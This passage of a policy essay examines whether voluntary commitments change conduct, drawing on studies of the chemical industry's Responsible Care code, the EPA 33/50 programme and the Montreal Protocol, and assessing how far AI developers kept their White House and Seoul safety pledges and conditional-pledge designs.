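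Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and predicted each plant's membership from factors that should not affect its own pollution, such as conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of progress.

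Membership could increase pollution if it shielded companies from pressure to clean up. But the method assumes that a company's plants learn little from each other about controlling pollution, and the size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

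### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. Comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate is also statistically weak, since it is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

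In a presentation of this research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why the code might have improved safety but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and closer attention from managers can often prevent them. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may bring the company no profit. So the code seems to have worked where following it was already in companies' interest. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow agreement, but it may still have saved lives, because companies don't always take precautions that would pay for themselves.

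### Adding outside inspectors

Both pollution studies identified the lack of outside checks as a weakness. From 2005, the association required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. This doesn't contradict the earlier safety result, because the 2018 study measured only what certification added to the effect of membership.

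One likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study, certification required a company to have procedures for setting and meeting environmental goals but didn't set a level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. They also found some signs of larger reductions at members' plants in 2009 and 2010, but these came during and just after a recession and did not hold up in every calculation.

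Third-party certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. The same draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. ISO 14001 auditors also check procedures, so procedural audits aren't always useless. But those plants had chosen certification, while Responsible Care required it of every member, including those that may have wanted only the label.

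### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, and their plants accounted for more than 60 percent of the releases. Companies could choose their own goals. The EPA offered them publicity and certificates but did not penalise those that dropped out.

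According to the EPA's final report, *33/50 Program: The Final Record* (1999), releases fell 55 percent, from about 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 672 million in 1995, and the programme reached its final target a year early. But more than a quarter of that drop had happened by 1990, before the programme existed. The United States also banned production of two of the chemicals because of an international agreement to protect the ozone layer, although releases of the other fifteen still fell by 50 percent.

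Companies that didn't join also made large cuts. The table compares the two groups, with yearly rates calculated from the EPA's totals.

| | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | Average yearly fall, 1988–90 | Average yearly fall, 1990–95 | Total fall, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 64% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 3.6% | 8.5% | 40% |

If participants' releases had fallen only as fast as non-participants' after 1990, they would have been about 140 million pounds higher in 1995, a difference of about a sixth of the total reduction since 1988. This may overstate the programme's effect, because participants were already cutting their releases faster than non-participants before it began, and the gap between the two groups' yearly rates then narrowed slightly. It could also understate the effect, because participants may have made their easiest cuts first,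 and the publicity may have encouraged some companies outside the programme to act too.

Economists disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program reduced chemical releases. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that participating chemical companies reduced their releases more than non-participants did. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also found significantly faster reductions among participants. But *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) found no link between participation and the decline in releases.

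Vidovic and Khanna's study covered 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies and compared facilities that had made their own commitment with ones that had not. This avoids comparing very different companies, but it could hide some of the programme's effect, because a company that had promised to cut its total releases might have made the cuts at any of its facilities, including those in the comparison group. The programme probably had some effect, but the 55 percent figure greatly overstates it.

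Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure, 593 kept them and 186 did not. Releases from the companies that missed their goals rose by about 1 percent between 1990 and 1995.

### What defenders of codes can claim

A wider review of voluntary programmes also found disappointing performance. Nicole Darnall and a colleague, Sides, combined the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007, as Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports. Some companies took credit for joining without pursuing the programmes' goals, which were often weak. Darnall said that companies do better when their goals are specific and challenging, and that some companies outside the programmes may set themselves stronger goals.

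Even so, codes can help useful methods spread. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, a study of the 33/50 programme, found that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution, after accounting for differences in who joined. The effect of this change on total releases is disputed.

Defenders also argue that codes help industries measure their performance. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45 percent since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants have risen 2 percent. The association deserves credit for publishing the unflattering figure, but data on members alone can't show whether membership caused either change. Economists were able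 to test the code using figures that companies had to report under a law Congress passed in 1986 in response to Bhopal. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is probably one of them, because developers have no comparable duty to report, in a common unit, how much danger they create.

A code can also prepare companies for a later law. Vidovic and colleagues report in a draft that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002. Companies that already followed those practices would have found the new rules easier to meet and had less reason to oppose them. The figures suggest that having a code didn't prevent regulation, though they don't show that the code led to it.

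### When codes changed conduct

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective codes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that they have impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that impartial checks do little if they don't measure results and nobody acts when results are poor. By contrast, a government regulator backed nuclear operators' inspections of one another.

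Voluntary codes are most likely to change conduct when the precaution also benefits the company that takes it. A code might therefore persuade AI developers to protect their models from theft, since they could lose their lead if a model were stolen. Delaying a profitable release is more like cutting pollution, because the company loses money while much of the benefit goes to others. A promise to delay would work only if it specified exactly when the developer must wait, outsiders could check whether the developer had done so, and someone had the power to impose a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

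## Voluntary AI safety commitments since 2023 and how far they were kept

AI developers made two well-documented sets of joint safety promises, one to the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set carries a penalty for breaking it. Most of the White House promises concern testing, reporting and research, which a company can usually do without losing sales. At Seoul, companies also promised to hold back any model they couldn't make safe enough, which could mean giving up a product.

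### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. That September, eight more companies signed, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple joined in July 2024.

Two of the eight commitments deal with product safety. Companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. The two security commitments are to protect model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, on public trust, are to label AI-generated sound and images, report what models can and can't do, study social harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

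It wasn't clear which models the commitments covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July text as applying to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier." If "current" meant at the time of each model's release, a company that stayed behind the leader could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

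On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

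Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, though the text states that this should be possible to assess. The text also allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues compared the White House commitments with what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, which required 480 judgements in total. Two of the four researchers made each judgement separately. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and all four discussed the rest. They used only the companies' own publications, not leaks or press reports, so a company could raise its score by disclosing more.

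The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. All 16 got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium set up by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government non-public information, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every risk the commitments mention. The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was 34 percent, and half the companies scored zero. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, with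 eleven companies scoring zero and none scoring above 67 percent.

The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models automatically got all four points. Palantir got four of its 11 total points this way. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84 percent. Most of them help run a joint industry standard for labelling, which makes this one of the better examples of companies cooperating.

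The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's ordinary business already came closer to meeting the commitments. Inflection's score supports this. It signed in July but scored 37 percent, the same as Palantir and Stability AI. The other six July signatories averaged 74 percent, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Being a large developer with the staff to test models and write reports seems to have mattered more than signing early.

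### What a disclosure score can show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly.

This matters most for security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points for protecting weights, and all five had valuable models to guard. Several of the other eleven companies had less to steal. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, and Palantir mostly relied on models built by others. The 17 percent is therefore good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether companies guarded their models, but weak evidence that they didn't. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others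 could probably have said more without much danger.

The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company was also doing something that undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

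Yes-or-no indicators also don't measure how well a company did something. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, cites the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to report flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A company that tests this way can still get its point for red-teaming. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company ever postponed a release because of its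 test results.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it measured each company only once and every company in it had signed. Economists studying Responsible Care, by contrast, could compare chemical plants inside and outside the program over many years. OpenAI may have scored 83 percent because it changed a great deal after July 2023 or because it was already doing most of these things. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report, for instance after six months, what they have done to meet each one, partly so that outsiders can distinguish new measures from existing ones. The White House Accord of September 2026, a newer set of voluntary promises, provides for outside auditors.

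### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company either published one or didn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes twelve companies that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed, including all three Chinese ones.

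Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Several companies published theirs around the time of the French summit, when the promise was due. That month, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. xAI had only a draft and didn't finish its framework until August.

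### How assessors rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. The scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

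The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Most described their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help to someone planning an attack, without saying how much help would count. Some thresholds are more specific. A model crosses one of OpenAI's, for example, if it speeds up AI research so much that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But an outsider would struggle to tell from most of these documents whether a model had crossed a threshold, although under the Seoul text that should be possible.

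Companies' commitments to halt development were also weak. No company scored above 50 percent for having a clear policy to halt it when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI, one of the four with the top score, said it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable."

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both made some of their promises vaguer. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in its final version it says only that it may give some of them access to unredacted documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal councils that review its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function." Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though the Seoul text requires companies to give their reasons. They contrast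 this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. Anthropic therefore met the Seoul requirement, but the promise it weakened was more important.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader assessment from July, was hardly more favourable. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no framework more than two years after Seoul.

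The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, since their customers can add the safeguards they need. This is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the document it promised.

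Ratings like these may put some pressure on companies. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey in 2026, though hardly any were interested at first. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. If so, it has so far increased their willingness to answer questions more than it has strengthened their promises to pause.

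### Two disputed releases

In April 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without the safety report that usually accompanies its releases, and it apparently had no plans to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," according to AllSides (2025).

The commitments give OpenAI a reasonable defence. The White House text covers only models more powerful overall than the company's best or the industry's best, depending on the version. OpenAI made a narrower claim for GPT-4.1, saying that it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. The Seoul definition is a little wider, since it includes models that match the most advanced ones. But under both, OpenAI itself decided whether its model qualified. A company in a hurry could likewise say that the commitments don't cover any model that is better at some things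 and worse at others, even if it is better at something dangerous.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model so far, but published no safety report at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke promises Google had made at the White House and at an international summit. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental", although anyone could already use the model for free. Fortune reported that Google later called the accusation "inaccurate", published a six-page document and said that a fuller report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager."

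In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, are rigorously checked by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But the institute received Gemini 2.5 only after its release, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

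Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The Seoul text commits companies to reporting their models' capabilities and limitations but doesn't set a date, so a late report may comply. It also commits them to assessing risks before release, which Google may well have done, and to taking account of government tests only "as appropriate." The accusation is stronger on openness. Companies promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in their risk assessments, and Google had earlier failed to answer when journalists asked whether it had shared the model with any government. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework still didn't commit the company to publishing its test results.

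Both disputes arose the spring after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and they involved the first- and third-ranked companies. A high score for past disclosure evidently didn't guarantee a prompt safety report for the next model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that transparency about large AI models also declined in general in 2025, after improving the year before.

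### The "race to the top"

Supporters of Anthropic's strategy call it a "race to the top", in which one careful company leads its rivals to be more careful too, and safety frameworks are probably their best example. Anthropic published the first, and eleven other companies have since published their own. In most of them, the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and adds safeguards as those capabilities appear. Rules in the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks, so Anthropic's policy has helped to shape the law.

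Other influences besides Anthropic's example pushed companies to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that the idea came from METR. Six leading developers also published safety policies for a British government summit in the autumn of 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Companies then promised at Seoul to publish frameworks by a deadline. All twelve frameworks on METR's list belong to companies that signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had published none by July 2026. This suggests that a promise to governments did more than a rival's example. However, the companies that signed may have been the ones most willing to publish anyway, and the Chinese companies that did sign hadn't published frameworks by the end of 2025 either.

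AI companies have also left many of each other's best ideas uncopied, although one would expect companies competing to be safest to copy them. The documents are public, so the wording is easy to copy. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company with the strongest existing version of every provision would score 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points more than the leader. The gap was widest in governance, which includes risk committees, risk officers and audits. Banks and airlines have long had these, so a lack of know-how is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

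Some of the strongest provisions came from companies that aren't at the frontier. G42, for example, promised annual external audits of its compliance. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may be more conscientious, but it is also easier to promise strict precautions for dangerous models for a company that doesn't expect to build any soon.

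Exit clauses also spread. By 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allowed the companies to judge their safeguards partly by what rivals were doing. Google DeepMind's second framework had no such provision, but its third allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release it from that promise. Each clause is defensible on its own, since a company that holds back alone may achieve little, but together they allow one careless developer to lower the standard for several others.

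The race to the top therefore seems to have happened in documents and procedures. It gave companies a common vocabulary and lawmakers a starting point, which may be its most important effect. There is much less evidence that it led companies to accept larger sacrifices. In the first half of 2026, the leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but their promises to pause had weakened.

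### Promises that would have delayed a product

The table orders some of the promises roughly by how much keeping them burdens a company. The burdens are estimates, while the results come from Wang and colleagues, METR and the Future of Life Institute.

| Promise | Main cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Almost none, since it helps sales | All 16 White House signatories did so |
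| Publish a safety framework | Staff time, and criticism if the company breaks it | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories did so by December 2025 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Prize money and embarrassing discoveries | Average score of 34 percent |
| Give the government non-public information | Less control over sensitive findings | 2 of 16 White House signatories had agreements to do so |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead | 6 of 20 Seoul signatories set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and 4 of the 6 have weakened their pledges |

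In December 2025, METR found that nine safety frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI covered both, although every Seoul signatory had promised to halt both if necessary. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as having retreated. Its index doesn't cover G42 or Microsoft.

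Protecting model weights is an exception to the pattern. It is expensive, yet eleven of the twelve frameworks include it, and companies describe it in more detail than their safeguards against misuse. But developers would have reasons to guard against theft even if they had not promised to.

A developer can keep a promise to stop at a threshold without ever having to stop, if it sees the threshold coming and has its safeguards ready in time. The promise has still served its purpose, but outsiders see no delay, so the company looks much the same as one that set its threshold too high or moved it. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the threshold is precise enough to test and the company doesn't change it.

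xAI's framework had neither quality for long. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results in tests of hacking ability exceeded them. The company published no safety document with the model, although it had committed itself to sharing its test results. When the final framework came out in August, the thresholds had gone. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and a draft binds nobody. But a company that can delete a threshold after its model has crossed it will never have to wait.

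## Conditional pledges and treaties outside AI

A developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model can fall behind if its rivals release theirs. A conditional pledge removes that risk because it binds nobody until enough others have joined. Some AI developers have made such pledges, but people in other fields have long used them to pay for public projects, cut pollution and limit navies. Their experience suggests that conditional pledges work well when the obstacle is distrust, but much less well when a competitor gains by staying out while the others hold back.

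### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute to a shared project if enough other people do too. Crowdfunding sites that refund everyone when a project misses its target use such contracts. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to stop a flood. A resident who helps when the others don't loses 100. If the others do build the dike, he gets 900 for helping and 950 for staying at home.

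If the mayor starts work only when enough people turn up to finish the dike, nobody risks wasting their effort, but each resident still does better by staying at home while others build it. If the mayor starts work only when everyone turns up, nobody can free-ride, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But a resident who expects even one absence still has no reason to turn up.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, people give as much as they like towards a streetlight and get their money back if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman set aside equilibria that rest on pointless choices or that small mistakes would upset. In all the others, the group gets the light whenever it is worth more than it costs. The result assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman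 acknowledge is a very strong assumption.

The result also depends on the light being all or nothing. When people choose how many streetlights to buy, a single round of contributions no longer guarantees a good outcome, because each person has a reason to give less if a dollar less only means a dollar's worth less light. AI developers face a similar difficulty because caution usually comes in degrees. Cutting a week of safety testing makes everyone only slightly less safe, so an agreement needs a clear threshold where falling slightly short has a large consequence.

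### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok proposes a dominant assurance contract to overcome pessimism about whether others will sign. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who did. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor asked for $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If everyone else donates and the project needs his money too, he gains $20 by donating and nothing by refusing. If he signs and the project falls short, he gets the bonus. He therefore does better by signing, whatever he expects the others to do, and if everyone reasons this way, the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

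In the stag hunt version of the six-developer example, each developer had to be about 84 percent sure that each rival would restrain itself before it would do the same. Suppose they sign a contract that takes effect only if all six join, and a foundation promises 1 point to every signatory if the contract fails. Signing brings 7 points if everyone signs and 1 point if somebody refuses, while refusing brings nothing, so each developer does better by signing no matter how much it trusts its rivals. But if the contract needs only four signatures, Tabarrok's analysis implies that four developers will sign and the other two will benefit without signing.

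*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project. Members knew only what the project was worth to themselves, but every project was worth at least 469 to the group. When contributors to a failed project only got their pledges back, the groups funded 43.5 percent of projects. When they also received a bonus of 20 percent of their pledges, the groups funded 60.5 percent. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, the groups funded 67 percent, although the difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant.

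The size of the shortfalls suggests that pessimism helped cause the failures. Failed projects fell short by an average of 86 dollars without a bonus, compared with 29 and 50 dollars under the two bonus schemes. In groups without a bonus, members who saw few early pledges were also less likely to contribute later.

A newer experiment deals with people who can earn more by holding out, such as landowners who hope their neighbours will sell to a developer first. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, reports that a bonus also helped in this case. By the second half of the sessions, owners agreed to 35 percent more sales, and groups reached the required number nearly twice as often as without a bonus.

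Students in the crowdfunding experiment couldn't withdraw their pledges, so it didn't test what happens when people promise to contribute and then don't pay, a problem AI developers would face. A bonus also needs a sponsor with enough money to matter to very large companies. The forum post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much when the organiser can't identify many people who value the project highly. Tabarrok calculated that when people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximising organiser with a large group designs a contract that succeeds only about half the time.

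### Why an agreement may stop at three

In the original six-developer game, a developer that exercises restraint loses 5 points and gives all six developers 2 points each. The smallest group that gains from restraint has three members. Each member gets a net 1 point, while each developer outside the group gets 6.

A treaty could try to do better with a minimum-participation clause, under which it binds nobody until a stated number of parties have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all international environmental treaties have one. If the six developers sign an agreement that requires all of them, each gets 7 points. If one refuses, the other five can drop the deal and get nothing, or sign a new one among themselves and get 5 each. Their threat to abandon the deal therefore isn't credible, and the developer that refused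 can expect them to go ahead, which gives it 10 points instead of 7.

The table shows what happens when a member leaves a group of each size.

| Members before one leaves | Each member gets | Each remaining member gets by carrying on | The leaver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0, because the other two stop |

A member of a group of four or more gains 3 points by leaving, because the remaining members still do better by continuing their restraint. A member of a group of three loses a point by leaving, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves. No outsider wants to join the three either, since joining would cut its score from 6 points to 3. A group of three is therefore stable, but it produces only half the benefit of full restraint, 21 points in total instead of 42. It may not even form, because every developer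 would rather be one of the three outside it.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties, which have no world government to enforce them. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a game with the same structure as the six-developer example and finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The upper limit depends on the payoffs, and may be below three countries for one problem and 200 or more for another.

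Unfortunately, the largest agreements are stable when their members gain the least from them. Suppose each act of restraint gave every developer only 0.9 points. No one would gain unless all six took part, so a threat to abandon the deal would be credible, but each developer would gain only 0.4 points. If each act gave every developer 4 points instead, full restraint would be worth 19 points to each, but the stable group would shrink to two and produce only a third of the possible benefit.

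Barrett's argument also weakens the case for relying on repeated dealings. The six developers could sustain restraint in a repeated game if each threatened to abandon it permanently after any defection. But once one of them had defected, all six would do better by negotiating a fresh start than by carrying out the threat. A developer that foresees this has less to fear from defecting. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that governments do renegotiate treaties, and that with three or more players it may be impossible to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation without outside enforcement.

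Companies have an advantage over countries because, as Barrett notes, they can sign contracts that a court will enforce where the law allows them to cooperate. A court could fine a developer for leaving such a contract, but it couldn't make the developer sign one.

Threats are more credible when the people who must carry them out have a reason to do so. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs and allowed the European Union to retaliate, so the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida's citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003, and the EU never had to impose them.

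### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, signed in 1987, is the best-known success among environmental treaties. It originally required members to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, from 1986 levels. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect only after at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By the time of DeSombre's *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, 170 states had joined, and some had already phased out entire classes of the chemicals.

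Conditions for collective action on CFCs were unusually favourable. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, reasonable substitutes were available and most countries expected the benefits of action to outweigh the costs. Some influential states even stood to gain by acting alone. In the six-developer example, a developer in that position would get more than 5 points from its own restraint, so it would need no agreement.

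The Protocol also banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. This gave countries a reason to join, and it stopped companies from moving production to a non-member while still selling to members. Barrett (2000) argues that the risk of companies moving abroad also made the threat to cut off trade credible. Cutting off trade usually hurts both sides, but if members had kept trading with non-members, production moving abroad would have offset much of their own reductions.

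A trade ban and a participation threshold can work together. Suppose members in the six-developer game also refuse to do business with outsiders, and each outsider loses 1 point per member. With only two members, a third developer gets 2 points by staying out and 1 by joining. With four members, a fifth gets 4 by staying out and 5 by joining, and the sixth then gets 5 by staying out and 7 by joining. So the ban can bring in everyone, but only once enough developers have joined, and a threshold can keep the agreement from starting until then.

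The Montreal threshold may have helped in this way, since two-thirds of the world market would be closed to outsiders from the start. But it probably did little by itself. It never delayed the treaty, which took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, also required a minimum number of ratifications, but Barrett (2008) finds that this did little to change countries' behavior. Kyoto had no trade penalty for staying out, and the United States stayed out. Canada and Japan then insisted on more generous accounting for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify.

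Comparing the two treaties can't isolate the effect of the trade ban, because cutting greenhouse gases also costs far more than replacing CFCs. A threat that works is also hard to observe, since nobody has to carry it out. The best direct evidence comes from Russia, which threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The other members hinted that they would restrict trade, and Barrett (2000) reports that their threat worked.

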